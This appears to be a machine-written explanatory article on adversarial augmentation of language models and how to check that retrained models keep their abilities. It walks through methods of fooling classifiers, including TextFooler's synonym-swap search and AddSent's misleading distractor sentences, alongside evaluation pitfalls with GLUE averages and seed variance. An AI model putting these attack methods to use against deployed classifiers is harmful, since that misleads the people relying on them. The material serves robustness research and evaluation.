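# Checking whether adversarially augmented language models keep their abilities and gain new failures

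## Adversarial augmentation and the two questions it raises

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the text around them. Developers often take a trained model and train it further on one task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out a two-stage recipe that is still common in research. In pre-training, they hid 15% of the word pieces in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles, about 3.3 billion words, and trained the network to guess what was missing. In fine-tuning, they added a small output layer and trained the network on labelled examples of a single task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, adjusting all of its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors, so one pre-trained network can be the starting point for many fine-tuned models.

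Language models can score well on fresh test data and still fail on inputs that a person would find no harder. An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or chosen to make a model err, but that a competent person would answer correctly. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) replaced about one word in six in short reviews of films with near-synonyms, and BERT's accuracy at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. This is below the roughly 50% that guessing would score because the attack keeps searching for a wording that the model gets wrong.

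Adversarial augmentation tries to fix a model's failures by adding adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to its training data. The term also covers training that generates new adversarial examples as it goes. The original model is the model before this training, and the modified model is the model after it. If the modified model resists the attack, we still need to check whether it can do what the original did and whether it makes errors that the original did not.

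### How developers obtain the examples

The most direct method edits the text. The edit can be as crude as a typo. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) gives the example of "foolish" changed to "fo01ish", which a reader understands at once. TextFooler, a synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, first finds the words that matter most to the model's prediction by deleting each word of a sentence in turn and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. For the most influential word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate similarity model. If a remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word. The attacker needs only the model's answers and confidence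 scores, not access to its internals.

Other edits apply to whole sentences. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) studied a test set that adds an empty phrase to a statement, as in "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true." The phrase doesn't change the meaning, but it changes how many words the statement shares with the text paired with it, and some models had come to rely on that overlap.

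Any such edit can teach the model a mistake. If a synonym changes the meaning of a sentence, for example, the old label is no longer correct. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, doubted that anyone could reliably make label-preserving word swaps without human checks. Instead of editing text, they perturbed the word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

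Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had introduced this method for text. Take the review "a good film". Its letters stay as they are. The training procedure computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the vectors would most increase the model's confidence in the correct label, and then moves the vectors a short distance ε the opposite way:

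r = −ε · g / ‖g‖

Here r is the shift and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The model must still answer "positive" after the shift. Without adversarial training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words fit into the same sentences. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. The shifted vector doesn't correspond to any actual word, so nobody could type it in. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method to stabilize a classifier, not to defend it against attackers.

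The method often improves results on ordinary test data. It cut error on a large set of film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random shifts cut it only to 7.20%. Zhu and colleagues later raised BERT's score on GLUE, an average over nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They contrast this with image recognition, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy on clean pictures by as much as 10% or 15%. But language models can lose accuracy too. Virtual adversarial training, a relative of Miyato's method that needs no labels, cut error on the large review set to 5.91% but raised it on a smaller set of short reviews from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the small set had too few labelled sentences, so training favored resistance to perturbation over correct answers.

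People can write the hard cases too. For *Beat the AI* (2020), annotators wrote questions about a passage, and the project kept only those that a model answered wrongly. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a similar process, repeated in rounds, for the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Each worker wrote ten hypotheses for one premise, saw the live model's prediction after each, and earned a bonus for every one that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far and started another round. In an invented example, a worker given the premise "The museum closed an hour before the bus arrived" might write "The passengers had time to see the exhibits", hoping that the model will miss the order of events.

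The last method comes from software testing. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduces AdaTest, a system in which a test is an input with an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative, but a commercial classifier did. A large language model proposes many similar tests, a person keeps the valid ones, and the developer fine-tunes the classifier on those it fails.

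These methods differ in the variety of cases they produce. A typo generator can make any number of examples of one kind of error, while human writers produce fewer but more varied cases. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) compares data augmentation with training on altered text and on altered embeddings, and notes that it was still unclear how adversarial training affects a model beyond its overall accuracy.

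### Retention, new failures and old ones

Retention means that the modified model performs as well as the original on the original task, within a stated margin. Evaluators measure it on the original test set, which is held-out data of the same kind as the original training data. A newly introduced failure is an input that the original model got right and the modified model gets wrong. An unrepaired failure is an input that both get wrong. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to run both models on the same inputs.

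An experiment by Ribeiro and Lundberg shows how a repair can produce a new failure. They started with a sentiment model that labelled neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. Fine-tuning on these failed tests corrected the errors, but the model then often labelled strongly worded negative sentences on the subject, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. It had learned to use the topic as a shortcut to the label. Another round of testing and fine-tuning corrected the errors on both kinds of sentence. They also give an example of an incomplete repair, in which a model handles the topics in its new training data but still fails on a related one, with a sentence such as "I have a work visa".

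The two kinds of failure need different responses. Unrepaired failures mean the training was not extensive enough, but they leave users no worse off than before. New failures result from the training itself and can affect users who had no trouble with the old model.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on small samples from challenge sets, which are test data that target one suspected weakness, and found that performance on the original task held up with some sets but fell with others. With the "and true is true" set, 100 examples were enough for one model to close over 90% of the gap between its challenge score and its original score, and its performance on the original task held up. With misspelled sentences, fine-tuning barely improved the challenge score and did not harm performance on the original task. With a set on numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but performance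 on the original task fell substantially.

That last result almost certainly does not reflect rapid learning of arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" answer 82% of the numerical set correctly. For example, when either phrase appeared in the hypothesis, the correct label was "neutral" 95% of the time. A model that learns such a rule will do well on the challenge set but will also apply the rule to ordinary sentences, where it is false.

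### The distractor experiment

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. The paper's attack, AddSent, appends a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the correct answer, John Elway. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

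AddSent builds these distractor sentences in four steps:

1. It alters the question, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and adjectives for their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
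4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. Where several versions survive, the attack uses the one that draws the worst answer from the model.

Jia and Liang measured success by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "John Elway" and a model returns "quarterback John Elway", two of its three words are correct (a precision of 2/3) and it includes both words of the right answer (a recall of 1). F1 is then 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale. Across sixteen published models, AddSent lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but that drop overstates the difficulty, because taking the worst result from several versions also captures ordinary human mistakes. With a single randomly chosen distractor, humans scored 89.2.

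Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF, a reading model from 2016, from scratch twice, once on the original data and once on the original data plus a distractor version of each training example. To save money, they skipped the crowdworkers and used the raw sentences from step 3. Strictly speaking, this was not fine-tuning, so the copy trained on the original data alone serves as the original model.

| Test data | F1, original training data | F1, with AddSent examples added | Change |
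|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 | +35.6 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 | +4.9 |

The training looks like a clear success in the first two rows. The attack had opened a gap of 41 points, and the retrained model closed 87% of it while losing less than a point on ordinary questions.

The last row contradicts most of that interpretation. AddSentMod is the same attack with two superficial changes. It puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and it draws the fake answers from a different list, so "Charles Babbage" replaces "Jeff Dean". Against this variant, the retrained model recovered only 12% of the gap. Jia and Liang concluded that it had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. Most of the remaining failure on AddSentMod is failure that retraining didn't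 fix, since the original model did nearly as badly.

The loss of 0.7 points on the original questions is small, possibly in part because of how the data was mixed. Liu and colleagues also trained BiDAF against distractors, but they continued training on 400 adversarial examples without any original data. This closed about 60% of the performance gap, but performance on the original test set fell by 7%. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the mixture is only a likely explanation. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also studied this loss and proposed changes to the fine-tuning method for question answering.

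### Varying the distractors

If the retrained model had learned the distractors' position and vocabulary, varying both should force it to learn something else. Wang and Bansal (2018) tested this in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* with an algorithm called AddSentDiverse. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type, so that no single name identifies the distractor. They used a stronger reading model than BiDAF and made adversarial examples 20% of the training data.

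| Training data | Original questions | Distractor last (AddSent) | Distractor first | Random position | First, new fake answers (AddSentMod) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

These results separate the effects of the two changes in AddSentMod. Moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so the model's main shortcut was the distractor's position. The reverse experiment supports this. A model trained with distractors only at the front scored 79.81 when they came first and 60.22 when they came last.

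AddSentDiverse removed nearly all of the difference between variants but lowered scores by 2.6 points on plain AddSent and 1.2 on the original questions. Wang and Bansal then gave the model extra inputs that mark synonyms and antonyms. With these inputs, the adversarially trained model scored 84.49 on the original questions, against 84.62 for the same design without adversarial training, so robustness did not require that loss on the original questions.

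Every test in the table uses a distractor that rewrites the question as a statement, and the training data varied the same two features as the tests. A score of 77.06 on AddSentMod is therefore good evidence that the model no longer depends on those features. It is much weaker evidence that the repair extends to distractors built differently, and Wang and Bansal say only that they hope their approach will carry over to other attacks that insert text.

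These scores are now dated. Within a year or so of Jia and Liang's paper, BERT reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, above the human score of 91.2 that they had quoted, and developers now also train chat models against prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The experiment's design is still useful because each of its three test sets catches something the others would miss. The original questions check whether the model can still read ordinary paragraphs. AddSent checks whether the training worked on its target. Without it, a low score on AddSentMod could mean that the model had learned nothing or that it had learned something too narrow. AddSentMod exposes the narrow shortcut, which would otherwise have looked like better reading.

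Even three rows cannot show whether the augmented model has new failures, because each row is an average. A net loss of 0.7 points could come from a handful of newly wrong answers, or from a hundred that are nearly offset by newly right ones. A model that tends to ignore the last sentence should do worse on ordinary questions whose answer is in that sentence, although the original paragraphs in its training data may have prevented this by rewarding it for reading to the end. An evaluator could check by scoring those questions separately for both models.

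## What GLUE and similar averages measure

The GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) score is a model's average across nine tasks. FreeLB training raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4. Many other claims that adversarial training preserves or improves a model's abilities are based on GLUE scores.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* to reward models that could handle more than one kind of language task. Most systems at the time did a single task and struggled with text from unfamiliar domains. The benchmark combines nine English datasets already in use. Some are deliberately small, on the theory that a model with little training data for a task has to use knowledge it learned elsewhere.

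### The nine tasks

| Task | What the model decides | Training | Development | Test | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 67,000 | 872 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 408 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,500 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
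| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 40,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does a premise entail a hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy on familiar and on new genres |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,463 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 277 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
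| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 71 | 146 | Accuracy |

The development sets are labelled examples for tuning a model before the final test. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) and *Adversarial GLUE* give their sizes. To get test set scores, researchers upload their model's answers to a website, which returns a score for each task and the average.

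A point means different things on different tasks. GLUE scores CoLA by Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and multiplies the result by 100. If 70% of the sentences in a test were grammatical, a model that called all of them grammatical would have 70% accuracy and a correlation of zero. BERT's 52.1 on CoLA therefore doesn't mean it gets half the sentences wrong.

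Wang and colleagues average the two metrics for any task that has two, then take the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. QQP and WNLI each count for one ninth of the result, although QQP has about 92% of all the test examples and WNLI has only 146. One more correct answer on WNLI raises that task's score by 0.68 points, while a model would need about 2,700 more correct answers to raise its QQP accuracy by as much.

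In WNLI, the correct answer is "not entailment" for 65.1% of the test examples, and no system in the GLUE paper beat a program that always gives this answer without reading the sentences. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, scores 65.1 on WNLI both with and without FreeLB training. This score counts for one ninth of the average and is the same as the program's.

For models like BERT, a GLUE score describes a training method rather than a single model. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately for each task, so their 79.4 is an average over nine classifiers. Someone who has adversarially trained only a film-review classifier would have to repeat the training on the other eight tasks to report a GLUE average.

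### The diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of 1,100 examples that they kept out of the average. Each is a pair of sentences tagged with the feature of language it tests. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, and a model that only counts shared words can't tell the two directions apart. The tags cover 33 phenomena in four groups: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and knowledge of the world. Because they picked the examples by hand, they recommend using the results to compare models with each other and advise against treating them as a measure of general ability.

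The GLUE baselines show why such a set is useful. Adding ELMo, an early kind of pre-trained word vector that takes context into account, to a simple network raised its GLUE average from 63.9 to 66.4. On the diagnostic set, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the network's score for double negation rose from 4 to 42, but its score for negation inside a word (as in "unhappy") fell from 53 to 20. Each of these scores is based on few sentences, because 33 phenomena share 1,100 examples, but the average gave no sign of either change.

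### Passing the human baseline

The best system in the GLUE paper scored 70.0, and Wang and colleagues concluded that solving the benchmark was beyond the methods of the time. About a year later, in May 2019, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models had passed the level of non-expert humans and offered a replacement with harder tasks and the same single-number format. For chat models, evaluators later turned to MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems in words) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). Each of these also reduces many examples to an average.

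"Passing humans" on GLUE meant having a higher average score. The human average is 87.1. In a copy of the leaderboard from September 2019, Zhu and colleagues' best entry has 88.8. It combines seven copies of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, for each task. The entry trails the human scores on five of the nine tasks: SST-2, STS-B, MNLI, RTE and WNLI. The gap is 4.9 points on RTE and 6.9 on WNLI. Its average is higher because it leads by 12.6 points on QQP, where the human annotators did poorly, and by about 8 each on MRPC and QNLI.

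*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how GLUE became a general marker of progress in the field. GLUE's framing encouraged this by suggesting that success on its tasks was at least a step towards a full solution to language understanding. An evaluator checking a modified model can easily make a similar mistake by reading an unchanged GLUE score, which covers only nine datasets, as a measure of the model's abilities in general.

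### GLUE as the target

Some researchers use adversarial training to raise a model's GLUE score. Others use it to make a model more resistant to an attack, and run GLUE to check whether the model has become worse at anything else.

FreeLB belongs to the first kind. It shifts a sentence's word vectors in several small steps, each of which increases the model's error. At each step it also records how the model's parameters should change, and after the last step it updates them once with the average of those changes. The model in effect trains on several shifted versions of each sentence, with little more computation than it takes to find the last one.

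From the published task scores, we can rebuild the gain for BERT-base (where a task has two metrics, the table gives their mean):

| Task | BERT-base | With FreeLB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 52.1 | 54.5 | +2.4 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 93.6 | +0.1 |
| MRPC | 86.85 | 85.8 | −1.05 |
| STS-B | 86.45 | 87.2 | +0.75 |
| QQP | 80.2 | 81.15 | +0.95 |
| MNLI | 84.0 | 85.15 | +1.15 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 91.8 | +1.3 |
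| RTE | 66.4 | 70.1 | +3.7 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 |
| Average | 78.34 | 79.38 | +1.03 |

CoLA and RTE account for 6.1 of the 9.3 points gained across the tasks, about two thirds, but contain only around 1% of the test examples. MRPC accuracy fell from 84.8 to 83.5, a net loss of about 22 correct answers on 1,700 sentence pairs, which could be chance. For RoBERTa, the average rose by only 0.3 points, from 88.5 to 88.8.

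SMART, the method of Jiang and colleagues, also works on word vectors but adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · R

R is the largest change in the model's output that a tiny shift of the vectors can cause, averaged over the training sentences, and λ sets its weight. The penalty doesn't use the correct label and only pushes the model to give similar outputs for nearly identical inputs. SMART also discourages any single update from changing the model's outputs much, which is meant to preserve what the network learned in pre-training.

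On the development sets of the eight tasks other than WNLI, SMART raised BERT-base's average from 81.5 to 83.8. Here too, CoLA and RTE account for two thirds of the gain. RTE rose from 63.5 to 71.2, which is about 21 more correct answers on its 277 examples.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much each component contributes by removing them one at a time. RTE still reached 70.8 without the adversarial penalty and 71.2 without the limit on updates, so either component alone was enough to raise the score. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where plain BERT scored 84.5, the method without the penalty scored 84.8 and the full method scored 85.6. The adversarial examples may therefore contribute little to a higher GLUE score after "adversarial training".

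A higher score also does not imply a more robust model. Zhu and colleagues measured how much a small shift in the vectors could raise a model's loss on examples it classified correctly. On CoLA, the typical worst-case rise for RoBERTa was 0.0006 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.0128 with PGD, the standard adversarial method that FreeLB builds on. The PGD model was about twenty times as sensitive, yet it scored higher, 70.84 against 69.91. On MRPC, FreeLB cut the rise from 0.0102 to 0.0036 and scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was only about two sentence pairs, too small to attribute to robustness.

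### GLUE as a check for side effects

Yoo and Qi (2021) present a method called A2T in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. Like TextFooler, A2T swaps words for near-synonyms, but it finds the important words faster, with a single gradient calculation. After one round of ordinary training, it attacks the model before each of three further rounds and adds adversarial examples equal to about 20% of the training set. In a variant called A2T-MLM, BERT proposes the replacements by predicting which words would fit in the gap.

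The attack was much less effective after A2T training. Its success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7% on long film reviews from the IMDB website, and from 53.3% to 15.6% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those in MNLI. The TextFooler attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0% on IMDB but rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses.

To look for side effects, Yoo and Qi tested each model both on its own kind of data and on a related dataset that it had not trained on. They didn't compute a GLUE average. The one GLUE task they used was MNLI, as the unfamiliar test for models trained on SNLI. These are the accuracies for BERT, averaged over the whole table in the last row:

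| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 90.67 |
| Short film reviews | Short film reviews | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 |
| Short film reviews | Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 85.32 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 85.01 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 |
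| SNLI | MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 70.93 |
| Average | | 88.80 | 88.87 | 86.56 |

The average summarizes the A2T-MLM column well. Accuracy fell in all eight rows, and the mean fell by 2.2 points. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT often generated words that fit the sentence but changed its meaning, so the model trained on wrong labels. This kind of damage affects many inputs, so an average over almost any set of tasks would show it.

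The average for A2T itself rose by 0.07, but the fourth row shows a loss that testing only on film reviews would have missed. The model trained on short film reviews gained 0.21 points on its own test set, about two reviews in a thousand, but lost 2.15 points on Yelp, or roughly 800 of the 38,000 test reviews.

Even that loss may not be specific to adversarial training. Yoo and Qi also trained models on extra data made by two ordinary methods, one of which translates a sentence into German and back. Both lowered the Yelp score by about 1.1 points, so half the drop could come from adding any artificial text to a small training set.

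### The case for the average

An average like GLUE's is quick to obtain because the datasets and labels already exist and fine-tuning a small model takes little time. It also lets groups working independently compare their methods on the same tests. A developer who writes a new test after training may write one that the model passes, but the people who built the benchmark had no stake in the repair being evaluated.

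Scores on the 2019 leaderboard are not all directly comparable, because some entries are single models and others combine several. The highest SMART entry, at 89.9, mixes single models and ensembles, and also uses multi-task training and additional data. SMART on a single RoBERTa scored 88.4. The gap between 89.9 and the score of a single fine-tuned model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

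### How an average hides a loss

GLUE averages nine equally weighted tasks, so a change on one task moves the average by one-ninth as much. A model that loses 9 points on RTE and stays the same on the other eight tasks loses 1 point of GLUE. If the training instead adds 1.125 points to each of the other eight, the average doesn't change.

The same thing happens inside a task. Suppose that 1% of the test examples contain a double negation, and that the modified model goes from 90% correct on these to 0%. Then

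loss on the task = 1% × 90 points = 0.9 points
loss on the GLUE average = 0.9 / 9 = 0.1 points

On MNLI this would mean about 177 new errors among 19,643 examples. A user whose text is full of double negations would find the model useless, yet the reported average would change only in its last printed digit. Gains on other tasks can easily offset the loss. For example, the 3.7 points that FreeLB added on RTE would offset complete failure on 4% of another task's inputs.

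If a type of input doesn't occur in the test data, a model's failures on it don't lower the average, however bad they are.

The GLUE website also lists each task's score, where a loss on one task isn't divided by nine. These scores are noisier than the average, since the result on a set as small as RTE's 277 development examples can move by a few points by chance. They also don't show losses within a task. To find those, an evaluator has to group the examples by type or compare the two models' answers one at a time, which is possible on the development sets because their labels are public.

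### Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* builds a second benchmark, AdvGLUE, from the types of input that GLUE lacks. It covers five of the nine tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE) and has 4,978 test examples from 14 attacks. Five attacks change words using typos, synonyms or both. Three rewrite the sentence's structure, and two append distractions such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The other four are collections of examples that people wrote or built from templates, including Jia and Liang's distractor sentences.

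Automatic attacks produce many bad examples, so the builders filtered the output of the word and structure attacks. They generated examples against three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) and kept only those that fooled all three. For word attacks, they then dropped examples that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and the builders kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

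This removed between 90% and 95% of the word-attack examples, depending on the task. According to the paper's breakdown, automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of all examples, mostly because the examples failed to fool the other models, and human judgment removed another 10 to 14 percentage points. The abstract instead attributes the losses to changed meanings and misled annotators. Workers rejected between about half and 70% of the examples that reached them. That rate matters more to an evaluator, because scoring a model on raw attack output will often mark a sensible answer wrong.

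Scores on the finished benchmark are low. ELECTRA-large, another relative of BERT, averages 93.2 on the ordinary development sets of the five tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. The 93.2 covers only five tasks, so it isn't comparable to the nine-task GLUE scores on the leaderboard. ELECTRA-large gets 23% right on the adversarial version of RTE, well below chance. The benchmark's builders chose examples that mislead models, so the drop does not estimate how often ELECTRA fails in normal use.

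The models' ranking is more informative than the drop in their scores. Of the six pre-trained models, ELECTRA had the highest average on ordinary data and the second-lowest on adversarial data. T5, a larger model, scored a point below RoBERTa on ordinary data and 6.6 points above it on AdvGLUE. An evaluator would have learned little from the ordinary averages about which model withstands attack.

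SMART and FreeLB also appear in the comparison, and their results are mixed. SMART left BERT's ordinary average almost unchanged, at 85.7 against 85.8, while its adversarial average fell from 33.7 to 30.3. Applied to RoBERTa, it raised both. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's adversarial average from 50.2 to 50.5, and the paper lists it among the methods that are particularly helpful for RoBERTa's robustness. The task scores don't support that:

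| AdvGLUE task | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.5 | 61.7 | +3.2 |
| MNLI | 45.2 | 29.6 | −15.6 |
| RTE | 45.4 | 62.2 | +16.8 |
| QNLI | 52.5 | 62.3 | +9.8 |
| QQP | 49.5 | 36.6 | −12.8 |
| Average | 50.2 | 50.5 | +0.3 |

Two large losses and two large gains almost cancel, so someone who read only the averages would conclude that FreeLB made hardly any difference. Variation between training runs may account for part of these changes, because the benchmark gives one result per model.

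There was no warning in the ordinary scores either. On the standard MNLI development set, the FreeLB model scored slightly higher than plain RoBERTa, at 90.6 against 89.7. It also led in the ordinary five-task average, 92.3 against 91.4, but partly because of how QQP was scored. The table lists only QQP accuracy for FreeLB, while RoBERTa's average also includes its lower F1 score. Using accuracy for both shrinks the lead to about 0.6 points.

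## Choosing comparison models and keeping test data separate

Chance differences between training runs may explain some of FreeLB's gains and losses on AdvGLUE, but they are only one problem with comparing a model before and after adversarial augmentation. Besides adding adversarial examples, augmentation usually gives the model more training steps, more examples overall, and a new random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the order of the training examples. Any of these can change the model's answers, even if none of the new examples is adversarial.

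A sound comparison therefore uses four models:

| Model | Training beyond the original | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | |
| Control model | Further training on the ordinary data it already had | Effect of further training |
| Ordinary-data model | The same number of steps, with new ordinary examples added | Effect of more data |
| Modified model | The same number of steps, with equally many adversarial examples added | Effect of the adversarial content |

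A developer deciding whether to replace the original model mainly needs the first and last rows, since a loss hurts users whatever its cause. The middle rows help find the cause. If the control model has lost as much as the modified model, removing the adversarial examples won't help, and the developer should look at the training length or settings instead.

The last three models each need several runs with different seeds. The number of runs depends on the test and can be surprisingly large.

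### HANS and the 100 BERTs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS for models trained on MNLI. It targets three shortcuts that a model might use to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
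- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts, because the overlap rule gives the right answer in 2,158 of its training examples and the wrong one in only 261. For each shortcut, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 30,000 pairs in all. A model that always follows the shortcuts scores 100% on the half of HANS where they work and 0% on the rest. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of the pairs.

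McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, then fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and used the same data. Only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small output layer differed. These are the accuracies in percent, with the HANS rows covering pairs where the overlap rule fails:

| Test | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
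|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 | 17 |
| HANS, prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 | 18 |
| HANS, relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 | 14 |
| HANS, passives | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose an original model scores 10% on the swapped pairs and its adversarially trained successor scores 40%. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 17 × √2, or about 24 points. A 30-point gain would then not be unusual even if the new training examples had no effect.

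Averaging over n runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference between them to 17 × √(2/n), which is 10.8 points for five runs and 7.6 for ten. With ten runs per model, a 30-point gain in the mean is about four standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance. On MNLI itself, all 100 runs fall within 1.2 points of each other, so a few runs are enough to detect a loss of one or two points.

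The individual scores are worth reporting as well as the mean. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure on the overlap pairs and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups occupy separate regions of low training error. A mean across both groups may not describe a typical model in either.

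Seeds also matter on small ordinary test sets, but for a different reason. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, GLUE's small paraphrase task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, which the paper estimates would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test data. Most of the variation arose because some runs happened to suit those particular test sentences better than others. For BERT-large, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Two BERT-base runs would typically differ by about 1.1 points, so the 1.3-point fall in MRPC accuracy after FreeLB training is weak evidence of harm.

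### Comparing with equal amounts of ordinary data

Even with enough seeds, a gain over the original could come from the extra data alone. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using examples that crowdworkers had edited as little as possible to change the correct label. In an invented example, the premise is "A woman is reading on a train", and the worker changes the hypothesis from "A woman is reading" to "A woman is asleep". Such edits are meant to keep models from relying on shortcuts and need not fool any particular model, so they are not strictly adversarial, but they call for the same control for extra data.

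Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three sets: 1,700 ordinary examples from SNLI, those examples plus edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They then tested the models on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources. The model trained with edited examples did better than the one trained on 1,700 ordinary examples, so comparing only those two would have made the edits look successful. But it did no better than the model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. One likely reason is that the edited set was less varied than the larger ordinary set. It had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about twice as many as the 1,700 examples but only 70% as many as the larger ordinary set.

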